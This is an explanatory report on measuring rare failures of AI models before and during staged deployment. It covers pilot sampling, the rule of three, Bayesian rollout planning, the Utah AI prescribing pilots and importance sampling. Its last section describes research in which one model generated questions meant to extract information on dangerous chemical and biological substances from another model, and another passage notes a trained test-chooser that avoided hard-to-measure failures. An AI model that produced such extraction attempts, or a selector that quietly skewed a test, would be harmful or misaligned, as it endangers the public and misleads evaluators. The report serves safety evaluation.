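Neyman allocation is somewhat circular, since it requires the failure rates that the pilot is supposed to find. A developer could use the previous version's rates, or start with a proportional cohort and move places between strata as failures come in. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) includes such an adaptive design among the sampling methods it applies to AI models for code.

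Human reviewers' time may be scarcer than places in the pilot. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) combines a language model's scores for every document in a study with human scores for a stratified subset, which gives an estimate that is unbiased relative to human scoring. The assistant's developer could likewise have an AI model grade every conversation and have the clinicians grade a sample that overrepresents the crisis stratum.

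### When the keenest sites go first

Reweighting can correct only for traits that the developer has recorded. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) tested how much this matters using trials of letters from Opower, an American company that mails households comparisons of their electricity use with their neighbours'. By February 2013, electricity companies had run 111 randomised trials of the letters, covering 8.6 million households. Allcott used household data from the first ten sites to predict the average saving at the next 101.

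Conditions were favourable for predicting the later sites' results from the first ten. The early trials covered 508,000 households around the country, the letters varied little between sites, and Allcott had records of people's incomes, homes and energy use. The later sites saved 1.26% of their electricity on average, but reweighting the early households to resemble the later ones gave a forecast of 1.67%, and a regression adjustment gave 1.92%. The regression was less accurate than the unadjusted average of the first ten sites, about 1.7%. It raised the forecast because more of the later households had electric heating, which was associated with larger savings at the early sites. In a national programme, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560–920 million.

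Electricity companies in richer and more environmentalist areas tended to join first, and their customers responded more to the letters. Many companies also started with their heaviest users, who had more to save. Very little of the selection between companies seems to have been deliberate, since nobody yet knew where the letters would work best. The companies' recorded characteristics explained just under a third of the decline from earlier to later sites.

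An assistant's early business customers could differ from later ones in much the same way. The first hospital to volunteer may have unusually good technical staff who train every nurse to check the assistant's answers. Reweighting by the nurses' ages and specialities won't make its results apply to a hospital that gives nurses access without training. But Opower measured changes in human behaviour, whereas a fault such as confusing two medicines depends more on what the user types. Reweighting may work better for such faults than it did for Opower, and about as badly for harms that depend on what people do with the answers.

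Allcott recommends considering random selection of sites from the target population, within strata if there are only a few sites. In a simulation with the 111 Opower results, averages from randomly chosen sites became useful with relatively few sites. When Allcott instead added sites in the order in which they actually joined, the average stayed clearly worse than a random one until only 10 to 30 sites were left to add. Most of the benefit came from choosing at random, and stratifying by income and environmentalism reduced the random samples' error by about another 6.5% when there were fewer than 14 sites.

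Few researchers choose their sites randomly. Tipton cites a count of 273 social experiments in which only 7 did so, and many sites refuse when asked to take part. Allcott notes that researchers evaluating American job training approached 200 centres and 16 agreed. Software companies have an advantage because they can move randomly chosen users to a new version by default and let them opt out. Opower sent its letters the same way, and in the average programme only about 0.6% of households opted out in the first year.

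### Groups nobody thought of

A developer can stratify only by traits it has thought of. For example, the assistant might give worse answers to people who dictate their questions, a group nobody has considered. Random selection within the known strata is the best protection, because it includes unknown groups in roughly their true proportions. If 1% of users dictate, a random cohort of 20,000 will include about 200 of them.

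This won't help with people who haven't started using the product yet. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues, more fundamentally, that open-ended conversation may have no well-supported description of future inputs to sample from, because those inputs depend on users' choices, the interface and the model's own replies. It treats this problem as less serious for tasks with clear boundaries, and recommends that regulators require developers to state which tasks, populations, languages, tools and model versions their evidence covers. The objection is strongest for a new product. A developer with 100 million existing users can treat last month's traffic as a fair guide to next month's, though a poorer one to next year's.

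Stuart and colleagues offer a way to check whether the strata are missing something. They reweight the untreated people in a trial and compare their outcomes with those of the wider population. The assistant's developer could likewise reweight the current version's failure rate among pilot users and compare it with the known rate among all users. A mismatch would mean that the pilot users differ in some way the strata don't capture. A match is weaker evidence, because the new version may fail for new reasons. Allcott found a similar check uninformative for Opower, because weather largely determined how much electricity households used without the letters, while many other things affected how much the letters saved.

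The developer can also calculate how often the assistant would have to fail a missing group to change the decision. If the group holds 1% of conversations, the assistant would have to fail in about 2% of that group's conversations to double the overall failure rate. That 2% is five times the failure rate for people in crisis. It may seem implausible for people who dictate but quite plausible for speakers of a language the assistant wasn't trained on. Andridge, Song and West (2025) provide a more formal method for trials in *A Sensitivity Analysis Framework Using the Proxy Pattern–Mixture Model*. Researchers vary two parameters that describe how strongly unmeasured factors affect who takes part, and see how much the result changes. They need only summary data about the target population.

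### Traits the developer can't see

Privacy rules may prevent a developer from recording which users are under 18 or in crisis, and many users wouldn't want the developer to know. But the methods for extending results to a target population need data on the same traits from both the participants and that population, as *Identifying target populations to align with decision-makers' needs* points out for medical trials. The large study of ChatGPT use that produced the figures on names excluded minors, so it can't show what share of users are teenagers.

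The developer can ask the pilot's 20,000 users about themselves, with their consent, and estimate only each group's share among everyone else, so it doesn't need to label every account. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used an automated, privacy-preserving process to classify a representative sample of conversations by type of use. Shares of rare groups will still be uncertain. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures crisis conversations can change its figures significantly, and that it has to tolerate some false alarms to detect a useful fraction of these conversations.

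*Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues, 2018) covers the case in which researchers know a trait for the trial's participants but not for the population. The assistant's developer can try a range of values for the unknown share. If people in crisis account for between 1% and 4% of conversations, with ordinary users making up the difference, the overall rate is between 1.7 and 2.9 per 10,000. A developer willing to launch at 2.9 doesn't need to know the exact share, but one that would launch only below 2 needs to measure it better first.

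### Putting vulnerable people in a pilot

Enrichment means seeking out the people the assistant is most likely to hurt. In the example, the developer plans this in advance, and it raises the expected number of failures among people in crisis from 3 to 320.

Keeping them out of the pilot protects them for only four weeks. After launch, they would hold 20 million conversations a week, and the assistant would fail them 80,000 times in the first week, before anyone had measured the rate. Medicine has had a similar problem. *Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Trials* cites findings that trials would have excluded 28–68% of the HIV-positive women in one large American study. Doctors still had to treat such women, with less evidence about how they would respond.

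The added harm also depends on what these people would otherwise use. If the current assistant fails people in crisis 60 times per 10,000 conversations, moving 80,000 of their conversations to a version that fails 40 times per 10,000 prevents 160 failures. The developer doesn't know beforehand whether the new version will fail less often, but it can test for problems before involving anyone. OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and 91% of its answers met the company's standards. Because OpenAI had chosen conversations that were likely to go wrong, the other 9% shouldn't be used as the failure rate in the transfer formula. A poor score would still have been a good reason not to proceed. After such tests, a developer can admit consenting adults a few at a time, with clinicians watching and a helpline ready.

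Extra protection can make the pilot less like full deployment. In 2025 OpenAI began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which it considers more consistent in applying safety guidelines, as Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported. If a developer does this both in the pilot and after launch, the pilot tests the system that will be deployed. If clinicians step in only during the pilot, the developer should grade the assistant's original answers, before the clinicians' changes. Even then, the rest of each conversation will go differently than it would after launch.

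Consent makes the crisis stratum less representative too. People who can read an explanation of a pilot and agree to join are probably in less acute distress than those who can't, so the 320 failures may give a precise estimate that is too low. The developer can allow for this by using a higher failure rate for the stratum in the formula. If the true rate is 60 per 10,000 instead of 40, the overall rate rises from 2.1 to 2.5 per 10,000.

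## How much does a stage without failures prove about rare ones?

The assistant's ordinary failures occur at a rate of 2.1 per 10,000 conversations, so a representative pilot of 800,000 conversations would contain about 168 of them. More serious failures are much rarer, and a pilot may not contain any. If reviewers look for conversations in which the assistant recommends a fatal dose of medicine and find none, the assistant may never do this, or it may do it too rarely to appear in the pilot.

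### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability that a conversation contains this failure. If *p* is the same for every conversation and failures are independent, the chance that none of *n* conversations contains it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli use the same model for systems such as flight controls in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

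The developer can now work out how high *p* would have to be for a clean pilot to be surprising. By convention, statisticians treat a chance of 5% as surprising:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. The result is known as the rule of three. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 800,000 conversations without a failure, the bound is 3.75 per million, which at a billion conversations a week allows up to 3,750 fatal recommendations a week.

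The bound is the failure rate above which fewer than one pilot in 20 would have no failures. It isn't an estimate of the actual rate, which may be far lower. Rates somewhat below the bound can easily go unnoticed. If the assistant failed once in 800,000 conversations, 37% of pilots this size would have no failures, but the assistant would fail 1,250 times a week after launch.

A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or 5.9 per million, and gives the developer a real example to study. A clean pilot and a pilot with one failure are therefore fairly similar evidence about the rate, even if they feel very different to the people deciding whether to launch.

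A conversation counts towards *n* only if somebody would have noticed a failure in it. If clinicians read 8,000 of the 800,000 conversations and nobody checks the rest, the bound is 375 per million, or 375,000 failures a week. If an AI grader reads all 800,000 but catches only half of the fatal recommendations, the bound is 7,500 a week, twice what it would be if the grader caught every one.

The overall bound also doesn't show who would be harmed. In a proportional pilot, people in crisis have 16,000 conversations, so the bound for them alone is about 188 failures per million conversations. After launch they would have 20 million conversations a week, so their bound again allows 3,750 failures a week. The pilot therefore can't rule out that all the failures allowed by the overall bound would happen to people in crisis.

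### Forty conversations from each user

The calculation so far treats the 800,000 conversations as separate tests. But as with the 20 people in crisis, 40 conversations with one user are weaker evidence than 40 with different people.

Survey statisticians correct for such clustering by calculating an effective sample size:

effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of conversations per user and *ρ* is the within-user correlation. *ρ* is 0 if one conversation's result doesn't help predict the same user's other results, and 1 if each user's conversations either all fail or all succeed. With 40 conversations per user and a correlation of 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95. The effective sample falls to about 271,000, and the bound rises to 11 per million, or about 11,000 failures a week.

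This correction is only approximate for a count of zero, because statisticians derived it for the variance of an average. The developer also can't measure *ρ* for a failure that never occurred, but could use a value from more common failures or try several values. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a more cautious approach that looks for pessimistic bounds allowing for correlation between tests.

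Counting people rather than conversations avoids the problem. None of the 20,000 users met the failure in four weeks, so the 95% upper bound on the share of users who would is 3/20,000, or 15,000 people out of 100 million in any four weeks. This holds for any value of *ρ*, provided that the users are independent of one another. The correlation affects only how often the assistant fails each of those people. At this bound, one failure per person would mean 3,750 failures a week, about three per person would mean 11,000, and failures in all 40 of each person's conversations would mean 150,000.

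Clustering also makes a longer pilot less useful than a larger one. If the same 20,000 people continue for another four weeks, the effective sample grows from 271,000 to only 323,000, and with this correlation it can never exceed 400,000, however long they continue. Recruiting another 20,000 people for the original four weeks would double the effective sample from 271,000 to about 542,000.

### One failure in a billion

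A rate of one failure per billion conversations would mean about one fatal recommendation a week at full deployment. To rule out a higher rate, the developer needs 3 billion conversations without a failure, even if they are all independent. The pilot's 20,000 users would take about 288 years to have that many. To finish in four weeks, the pilot would need 75 million users, which is three quarters of full deployment. Full deployment would produce enough conversations in three weeks, but it would expose the public to the hazard before the developer had the evidence.

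Engineers faced this limit long before chatbots existed. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours, so waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000. They thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

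An online assistant is easier to test in this respect because a developer can run thousands of copies. Butler and Finelli also show that testing goes much faster when a system rarely receives inputs in service but can process them quickly in a test. If the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to 1.3 years. But the testers must also judge whether each answer is correct, which can take much longer than producing it. This is a serious obstacle when a clinician must check an assistant's medical answers.

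Repairing faults doesn't remove the limit either, because the common faults appear early and each later repair removes a rarer one. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program's failure probability fell from 98% per input after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the standard for flight, and the last fault would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

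In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how much test driving it would take to show that self-driving cars were no deadlier than human drivers, who were then killing about one person per 100 million miles in America. For 95% confidence, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which matches the rule of three. Strigini converts this to 12.5 years of non-stop driving by 100 cars at 25 miles an hour. For other comparisons, Kalra and Paddock found that the cars might need hundreds of billions of miles. They concluded that test driving alone couldn't establish safety before the cars went on sale.

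*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) expresses the limit as the chance of further operation without failure. If an observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees a program run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). The program therefore has a 50:50 chance of running for another *t*₀ without failing.

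The assistant's pilot contained 800,000 conversations, as many as full deployment would produce in eight minutes. The formula gives an even chance of a fatal recommendation within eight minutes of launch, and less than one chance in 1,000 of a first week without one. That estimate is too pessimistic for most real systems, because developers rarely start with no knowledge. Still, most of the confidence in a first week without a fatal recommendation has to come from something other than the pilot.

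### What earlier evidence can add

A developer has usually tested a model heavily before any pilot and has often run earlier versions of it. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge, expressed as prior probabilities, with the pilot's results. Choosing the prior is the hard part. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon see the results, as weather forecasters do. An expert in critical software, however, sees few products and seldom learns their true failure rates.

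Even a small doubt about a safety analysis can account for most of the estimated chance of failure. In an example from Strigini (2025), an analysis puts a system's chance of failure at one in 10 million per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is 1%, the overall chance of failure is about one in 1,000 per mission. Safe operation reduces this estimate, because a system that fails 1% of the time would probably fail early. After 500 missions without a failure, the overall chance falls to about 7 in a million. A pilot is therefore good at exposing large errors like this one, but much worse at distinguishing a very rare fault from no fault.

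*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires fewer guesses than an ordinary Bayesian analysis. The expert states only one or two probabilities that they can defend, and the method assumes the most pessimistic prior consistent with them. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates the effect for self-driving cars. If an assessor is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than the target, 69 million miles without a failure are enough for 95% confidence that they meet it, instead of 275 million.

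The saving comes from comparing two possibilities. In the worst case, the 90% belongs to a rate of exactly one hundredth of the target and the other 10% to a rate just above the target, where a clean run is least likely to expose it. If *x* is the number of trials multiplied by the target rate, confidence reaches 95% when

0.9*e*^(−0.01*x*) / (0.9*e*^(−0.01*x*) + 0.1*e*^(−*x*)) = 0.95

This gives *x* ≈ 0.75, compared with 3 under the rule of three. For a target of one in a billion, the assistant would need about 750 million clean conversations. That is a quarter of the original number, but still more than 900 times as many as in the pilot.

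Strigini and Povyakalo apply the same approach to a different question, which is whether the next stretch of operation will be clean. The expert supplies *P*, the probability that the dangerous fault is absent altogether. If the fault is present, it causes failures at some unknown rate *q*. After *s* clean conversations, the chance of *f* more is

(*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^(*s*+*f*)) / (*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^*s*)

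The method then uses the value of *q* that makes this chance as small as possible. This worst-case value lies between the extremes, because the clean pilot has practically ruled out a very high *q*, and at a very low *q* the fault would probably stay hidden in future too.

When the future period is as long as the past one, a prior confidence of 50% gives a chance of more than 80% that the next period will be clean, and a prior of 90% gives more than 95%. But the assistant's first week after launch would contain 1,250 times as many conversations as its pilot. Over that many conversations, a clean pilot raises a 90% prior to only about 90.1%.

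A developer might defend its 90% by pointing to its record. Littlewood and Strigini show that if *n* earlier products all succeeded, and the observer began with no opinion, the chance that the next will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes would therefore justify 90%. However, the new product has to resemble the old ones in every respect that matters, and they warn that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. Eight successful assistants that couldn't browse the web would be weak evidence that a web-browsing assistant will succeed.

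### Using each stage to justify the next

Bishop and colleagues turn this approach into a plan for expansion. They call it bootstrapping, because a little confidence permits a little operation, and if that goes well, the added confidence permits more. Their *confidence horizon* is the amount of future operation that a developer can allow while keeping the chance of any failure below a chosen limit. It is a multiple, *k*, of all the clean operation so far:

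horizon = *k* × past operation

The multiple *k* depends on the prior confidence that the fault is absent. For a 95% chance of no failure, *k* is 5 if that confidence is 92%, 1 if it is 82% and 0.2 if it is 50%.

With a 92% prior, the assistant's clean pilot would justify another 4 million conversations. The original 20,000 users would take 20 weeks to hold them, but 100 million users would take 40 minutes. The developer can therefore expand only as fast as the evidence grows. If every stage lasts four weeks and stays clean, the plan looks like this:

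| Stage | Users | Conversations in the stage | Total so far | Further conversations allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 0.8 million | 0.8 million | 4 million |
| 2 | 100,000 | 4 million | 4.8 million | 24 million |
| 3 | 600,000 | 24 million | 28.8 million | 144 million |
| 4 | 3.6 million | 144 million | 173 million | 864 million |
| 5 | 21.6 million | 864 million | 1.04 billion | 5.2 billion |

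After 20 weeks the developer could admit all 100 million users, who would hold 4 billion conversations in the next four weeks. If it instead admitted everyone right after the first stage, it would be relying almost entirely on the prior.

Bishop and colleagues convert the horizon into calendar time for steady growth. If new users arrive at a constant rate, total use grows with the square of time, so the horizon is (√(*k* + 1) − 1) times the period already completed. With *k* = 5, a year without failures justifies roughly another year and a half of operation, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size. If growth suddenly speeds up, the horizon is shorter still.

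The plan is sound only if the prior is. With a 92% prior, the chance of a failure at any point in the rollout is at most 8%, however many stages there are. With a 50% prior, each stage can increase the total number of conversations by only a fifth, so the developer needs about 40 further stages instead of four to pass a billion. Each stage would meet the 5% limit, but the risk over the whole rollout could approach 50%. A developer that reports only the risk of the next stage could conceal this overall risk, perhaps without realizing it.

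It is also hard to believe that a large language model is completely free of a fault such as recommending a fatal dose. Bishop and colleagues similarly doubt that self-driving cars on public roads could be free of faults. They think the argument better fits simple machines in controlled places, such as a crane in a factory. For complex systems, they suggest a prior that the failure rate is below some tiny value, which works while that rate would add almost no risk. If the assistant's rate might be one in a billion, this prior works for a pilot of 800,000 conversations but fails within the first week of full deployment. Bootstrapping may better suit one part of the assistant, such as a short piece of ordinary code that stops it from making payments.

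The argument from failure-free operation no longer holds after a single failure. Bishop and colleagues accept this for the early stages, when a serious accident would be alarming anyway, but even an acceptably safe system will eventually have one. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that under some pessimistic priors, no amount of failure-free operation after a failure can restore the required confidence. An assessor who wants to continue needs a more detailed prior and evidence to support the added detail.

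### When an update resets the count

All these calculations assume that the failure probability and the mix of conversations stay the same, but a model update can change the failure probability and new users can change the mix. If the developer replaces the model halfway through the pilot, the new version has completed only 400,000 conversations without a failure, and its bound is 7,500 failures a week instead of 3,750. With weekly updates, the latest version never has more than 200,000 such conversations, which gives a bound of 15,000.

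The developer can keep using the earlier evidence if it can show that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes work that extends conservative Bayesian inference to cases like this. But that claim needs evidence too. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a bad repair can increase the failure rate without limit, and that only a long run without failures afterwards seems able to rule this out. Bishop and colleagues add that repairs to machine-learning systems may push the failure rate up and down with no lasting improvement.

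Changing a banner on the assistant's home page is unlikely to matter, but retraining the model can alter answers that nobody meant to change. Even a better average score on a medical test wouldn't show that fatal recommendations had become rarer. For a fault this serious, the safest course is to restart the count after retraining and hold back other updates until the stage ends.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

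In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system made by Nolla Health writes patients' first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that oversight loosens over three stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Doctors then review decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, and after that they check a weekly sample.

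If doctors find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. At those rates, the next 10,000 patients would receive 300 or 60 wrong prescriptions, respectively. If the system mishandles an allergy that one patient in 500 has, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 500 patients has it, so the doctors would not see the error.

Sixty wrong prescriptions may be tolerable if the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments and the worst result is a rash. Restricting the system to that list probably protects patients more than 500 clean cases could. The same thresholds would be much too low for a system that prescribed heart drugs. The later checks can tighten the bound, but slowly. If doctors examine 50 cases a week, they need ten weeks to add another 500, and an update to the system in that time would make it harder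 to combine the cases from before and after it.

An older Utah pilot, run by Doctronic, renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. With no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.2% after the first 250 patients and 0.24% after all 1,250.

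The error rate in Doctronic's Utah pilot depends on what counts as an error. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over the first five months, reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew. When the first reviewer didn't approve a renewal, a second reviewed it. Counting those second reviews, at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The error rate is about 9% if every disagreement counts as an error, and about 3% if only renewals that neither doctor supported count. There were errors under both definitions, so the rule of three doesn't apply.

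These figures also leave out patients whose renewals the system wrongly declined to recommend. Salako and Muhammad found that records that don't distinguish types of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Utah's reviewers should therefore count wrongly issued and wrongly refused prescriptions separately, and define each before the first patient arrives.

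## Can hard cases be oversampled and full-deployment rates still be estimated?

In an ordinary pilot, nearly all conversations involve requests that the assistant handles well. If the developer knows which requests are dangerous, it can test them far more often than users make them and then correct for the oversampling. This is the same idea as recruiting extra people in crisis and reweighting by user group, but here the developer oversamples situations rather than people, and may do so thousands of times more heavily.

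Suppose the assistant is most likely to recommend a fatal dose when someone taking several medicines asks how to make up for missed tablets. These hard contexts make up 1 in 100,000 conversations, and the assistant fails in 2% of them. The pilot's 800,000 conversations would include about 8 hard contexts and an expected 0.16 failures, so the developer would have an 85% chance of seeing none. After launch, the assistant would face 10,000 hard contexts a week and recommend a fatal dose in 200 of them.

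If the developer instead tests the assistant on 50,000 hard contexts, it will see about 1,000 failures. It can then multiply the 2% failure rate by the frequency of 1 in 100,000 and by a billion weekly conversations, which gives an estimate of 200 failures a week. Chance alone would rarely move that estimate by more than 6%.

### Importance weights

The general method is *importance sampling*. The tester gives every case a weight:

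weight = case's frequency at full deployment / case's frequency in the test

estimated failure rate = sum of the weights of all failures / number of test conversations

Suppose a test contains 50,000 hard contexts and 50,000 ordinary conversations, and produces 1,000 failures, all in hard contexts. Hard contexts are 0.001% of full deployment but 50% of the test, so each has a weight of 0.00002 (0.001% divided by 50%). The 1,000 failures together count as 0.02 failures in 100,000 conversations, or 200 in a billion. Over many repetitions, such estimates average out to the true rate if the weights are right and every kind of conversation that can fail has some chance of entering the test.

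Each ordinary conversation in this test has a weight of about 2. A single failure among them would add 20,000 failures a week to the forecast, a hundred times what all 1,000 failures in hard contexts add. The test therefore measures the hard contexts very precisely but provides little information about everything else.

Without weights, the same test would suggest that the assistant fails in 1% of conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns against misreading its own difficult tests in this way.

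### Where the frequencies come from

If hard contexts make up 1 in 33,000 conversations, the assistant will fail about 600 times a week instead of 200. If they make up 1 in 300,000, it will fail about 67 times. A threefold error in the assumed frequency causes a threefold error in the estimated number of failures, and testing another 50,000 hard contexts won't reveal it.

The pilot is too small to measure this frequency well. Eight hard contexts in 800,000 conversations are consistent with a true frequency between about half and twice the observed rate, so the forecast could be anywhere from 90 to 390 failures a week. To estimate the frequency to within 10%, the developer needs to find nearly 400 hard contexts, which means searching about 40 million conversations. A developer whose existing product has a billion conversations a week can collect 40 million from it in seven hours.

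A person or an automatic system still has to recognise the hard contexts. If these occur in about one conversation in 100,000, a classifier that catches all of them but also wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in 100,000 will double the count. Their true frequency can also change as user behaviour changes, which OpenAI expects may affect its own estimates for sensitive conversations.

Social media companies have a similar problem when they estimate how often people see forbidden posts. If violations are more common in Groups than in the main feed, Meta samples views in Groups more heavily, according to its *Prevalence metric*. It reports the result as a range, such as 18 to 20 views in every 10,000. Meta finds that very rare violations require a very large sample even with this uneven sampling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*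 (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest draws a new random sample of views every day, using machine learning to guide the sampling and a language model to label the content.

Unfinished reviews can make the weights wrong. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) discusses this for videos on YouTube. Reviewers who want to remove bad videos quickly start with those that a classifier scores as most suspicious, so the videos they never reach mostly have low scores. If an analyst ignores the unreviewed videos, the suspicious ones count for too much. The analyst can correct this by reweighting by score, as the developer would by user group. This works if, among videos with the same score, reviewers are equally likely to skip good and bad ones. Clinicians who run out of time while reading the assistant's conversations would create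 the same bias, and the developer could correct it the same way.

Oversampling doesn't help with failures outside the enriched set. Suppose the assistant also recommends fatal doses 500 times a week to people who mix two languages in one question, and nobody has identified that as a hard context. A test made up only of missed-tablet questions would still give an estimate of 200 failures a week. The developer's evidence about everything else comes from its ordinary pilot, so it should report about 200 failures a week from the known hard contexts and, separately, the clean pilot's upper bound of 3,750 for the rest. It also needs to keep a random sample in its test, even though that sample will look inefficient next to the enriched one.

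### Making traffic more dangerous

Engineers have taken this method furthest with automated vehicles, which might otherwise need hundreds of millions of miles of test driving. In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues reduced the number of tests needed by making the surrounding traffic more dangerous (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*).

Researchers used large records of ordinary driving to build a simulator in which virtual drivers brake, accelerate and change lanes with realistic probabilities. They then trained a neural network to choose moments for one nearby car to do something awkward, such as cutting in, more often than a real driver would, while the other cars drove normally. If a real driver would cut in once in 10,000 such moments but the simulated driver does so half the time, a crash that follows gets a weight of 0.0002, the ratio of the real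 probability to the simulated one. If the test includes several unusual manoeuvres, the simulator multiplies their ratios together.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the vehicle crashed in about one in 310 enriched drives, compared with one in 6.3 million ordinary drives. After weighting, the crash rates, the types of crash and the speeds involved all agreed within the precision of the tests. The table shows how many drives each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

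| Setting | Ordinary tests | Enriched tests | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m drives | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km drives | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

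Training the network was difficult because almost nothing that happens on a road leads to a crash. Feng and colleagues discarded the moments when no manoeuvre by another car could affect the risk, which were more than 99% of all moments, and trained on the rest. But when they trained the network on drives it was controlling, the finished test underestimated the crash rate. Training rewarded low-variance estimates, which a network can produce by avoiding the kinds of crash that are hardest to measure. They corrected this by collecting the training drives with a fixed strategy that made the awkward manoeuvre 1% of the time. An AI developer that lets an algorithm choose its hard cases should check for the same problem, because a test that avoids the failures that are hardest to measure will look precise while underestimating the failure rate.

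The speed-up depends on several assumptions. Each weight contains the natural probability of a manoeuvre, so if real drivers cut in three times as often as the simulated ones, crashes caused by cutting in will get only a third of the weight they should. Any crash that could happen on a real road must also be possible in the test. The experiments varied road layouts and other vehicles, but Feng and colleagues left conditions such as weather for later work.

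In the track tests, a real Lincoln drove among virtual vehicles whose positions it received by radio, so a car that couldn't recognise a lorry in low sun could have passed. Feng and colleagues also simplified their model of human driving for these tests, because the full model would still have required around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group. The speed-up of more than 100,000 times applies to this simpler traffic.

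Nobody has a comparable simulator for an assistant, one that assigns a known probability to everything 100 million people might type. The developer can estimate from past traffic how often a broad category of question comes up, but not the probability of each question within it.

### Forecasting from questions that haven't failed yet

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so it might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. The *elicitation probability* of a question is the chance that one answer to it shows the behaviour the tester is worried about. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to forecast failures before any have occurred.

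An ordinary test records only whether each answer failed. Two sets of 1,000 questions might both produce no failures, even though the most dangerous question has an elicitation probability of one in a hundred in the first set and one in a billion in the second. The first set is much more worrying, and Jones and colleagues measure that difference.

They first estimate the elicitation probability, *p*, of each test question and convert it into a score:

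score = −log(−log *p*)

They then rank the questions by score. If a score is the highest of 1,000, about one question in 1,000 from the same source should reach it, and the tenth-highest score corresponds to one in 100. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, says that for many distributions the highest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called the Gumbel distribution. In its upper tail, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the score that only one question in *n* would exceed:

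log(1/*n*) = *a* × score + *b*

Suppose that among 1,000 questions, the tenth most dangerous has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the most dangerous has a probability of 10⁻⁴. Moving from the top one in 100 to the top one in 1,000 shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. The line implies that each further factor of ten shrinks it by another third, to −2.7 for the most dangerous of 10,000 questions and −1.8 for the most dangerous of 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 questions should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 1 in 60.

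This version uses only two points, so a change in one can shift the forecast substantially. If the most dangerous question's probability had been 10⁻⁴·⁵, about a third as high, the forecast for 100,000 questions would be one in 340 instead of one in 60. Fitting ten points reduces the effect of a single odd question, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts still depend on which questions happen to be in the test.

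### How good were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, an AI model wrote 100,000 questions designed to get the information out of another model. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these questions to make forecasts, then compared the forecasts with what happened on 10,000 to 90,000 others. They mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the answering model's word probabilities without generating thousands of answers.

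They compared their forecasts with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. Errors in the table are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity | Fit to the ten highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
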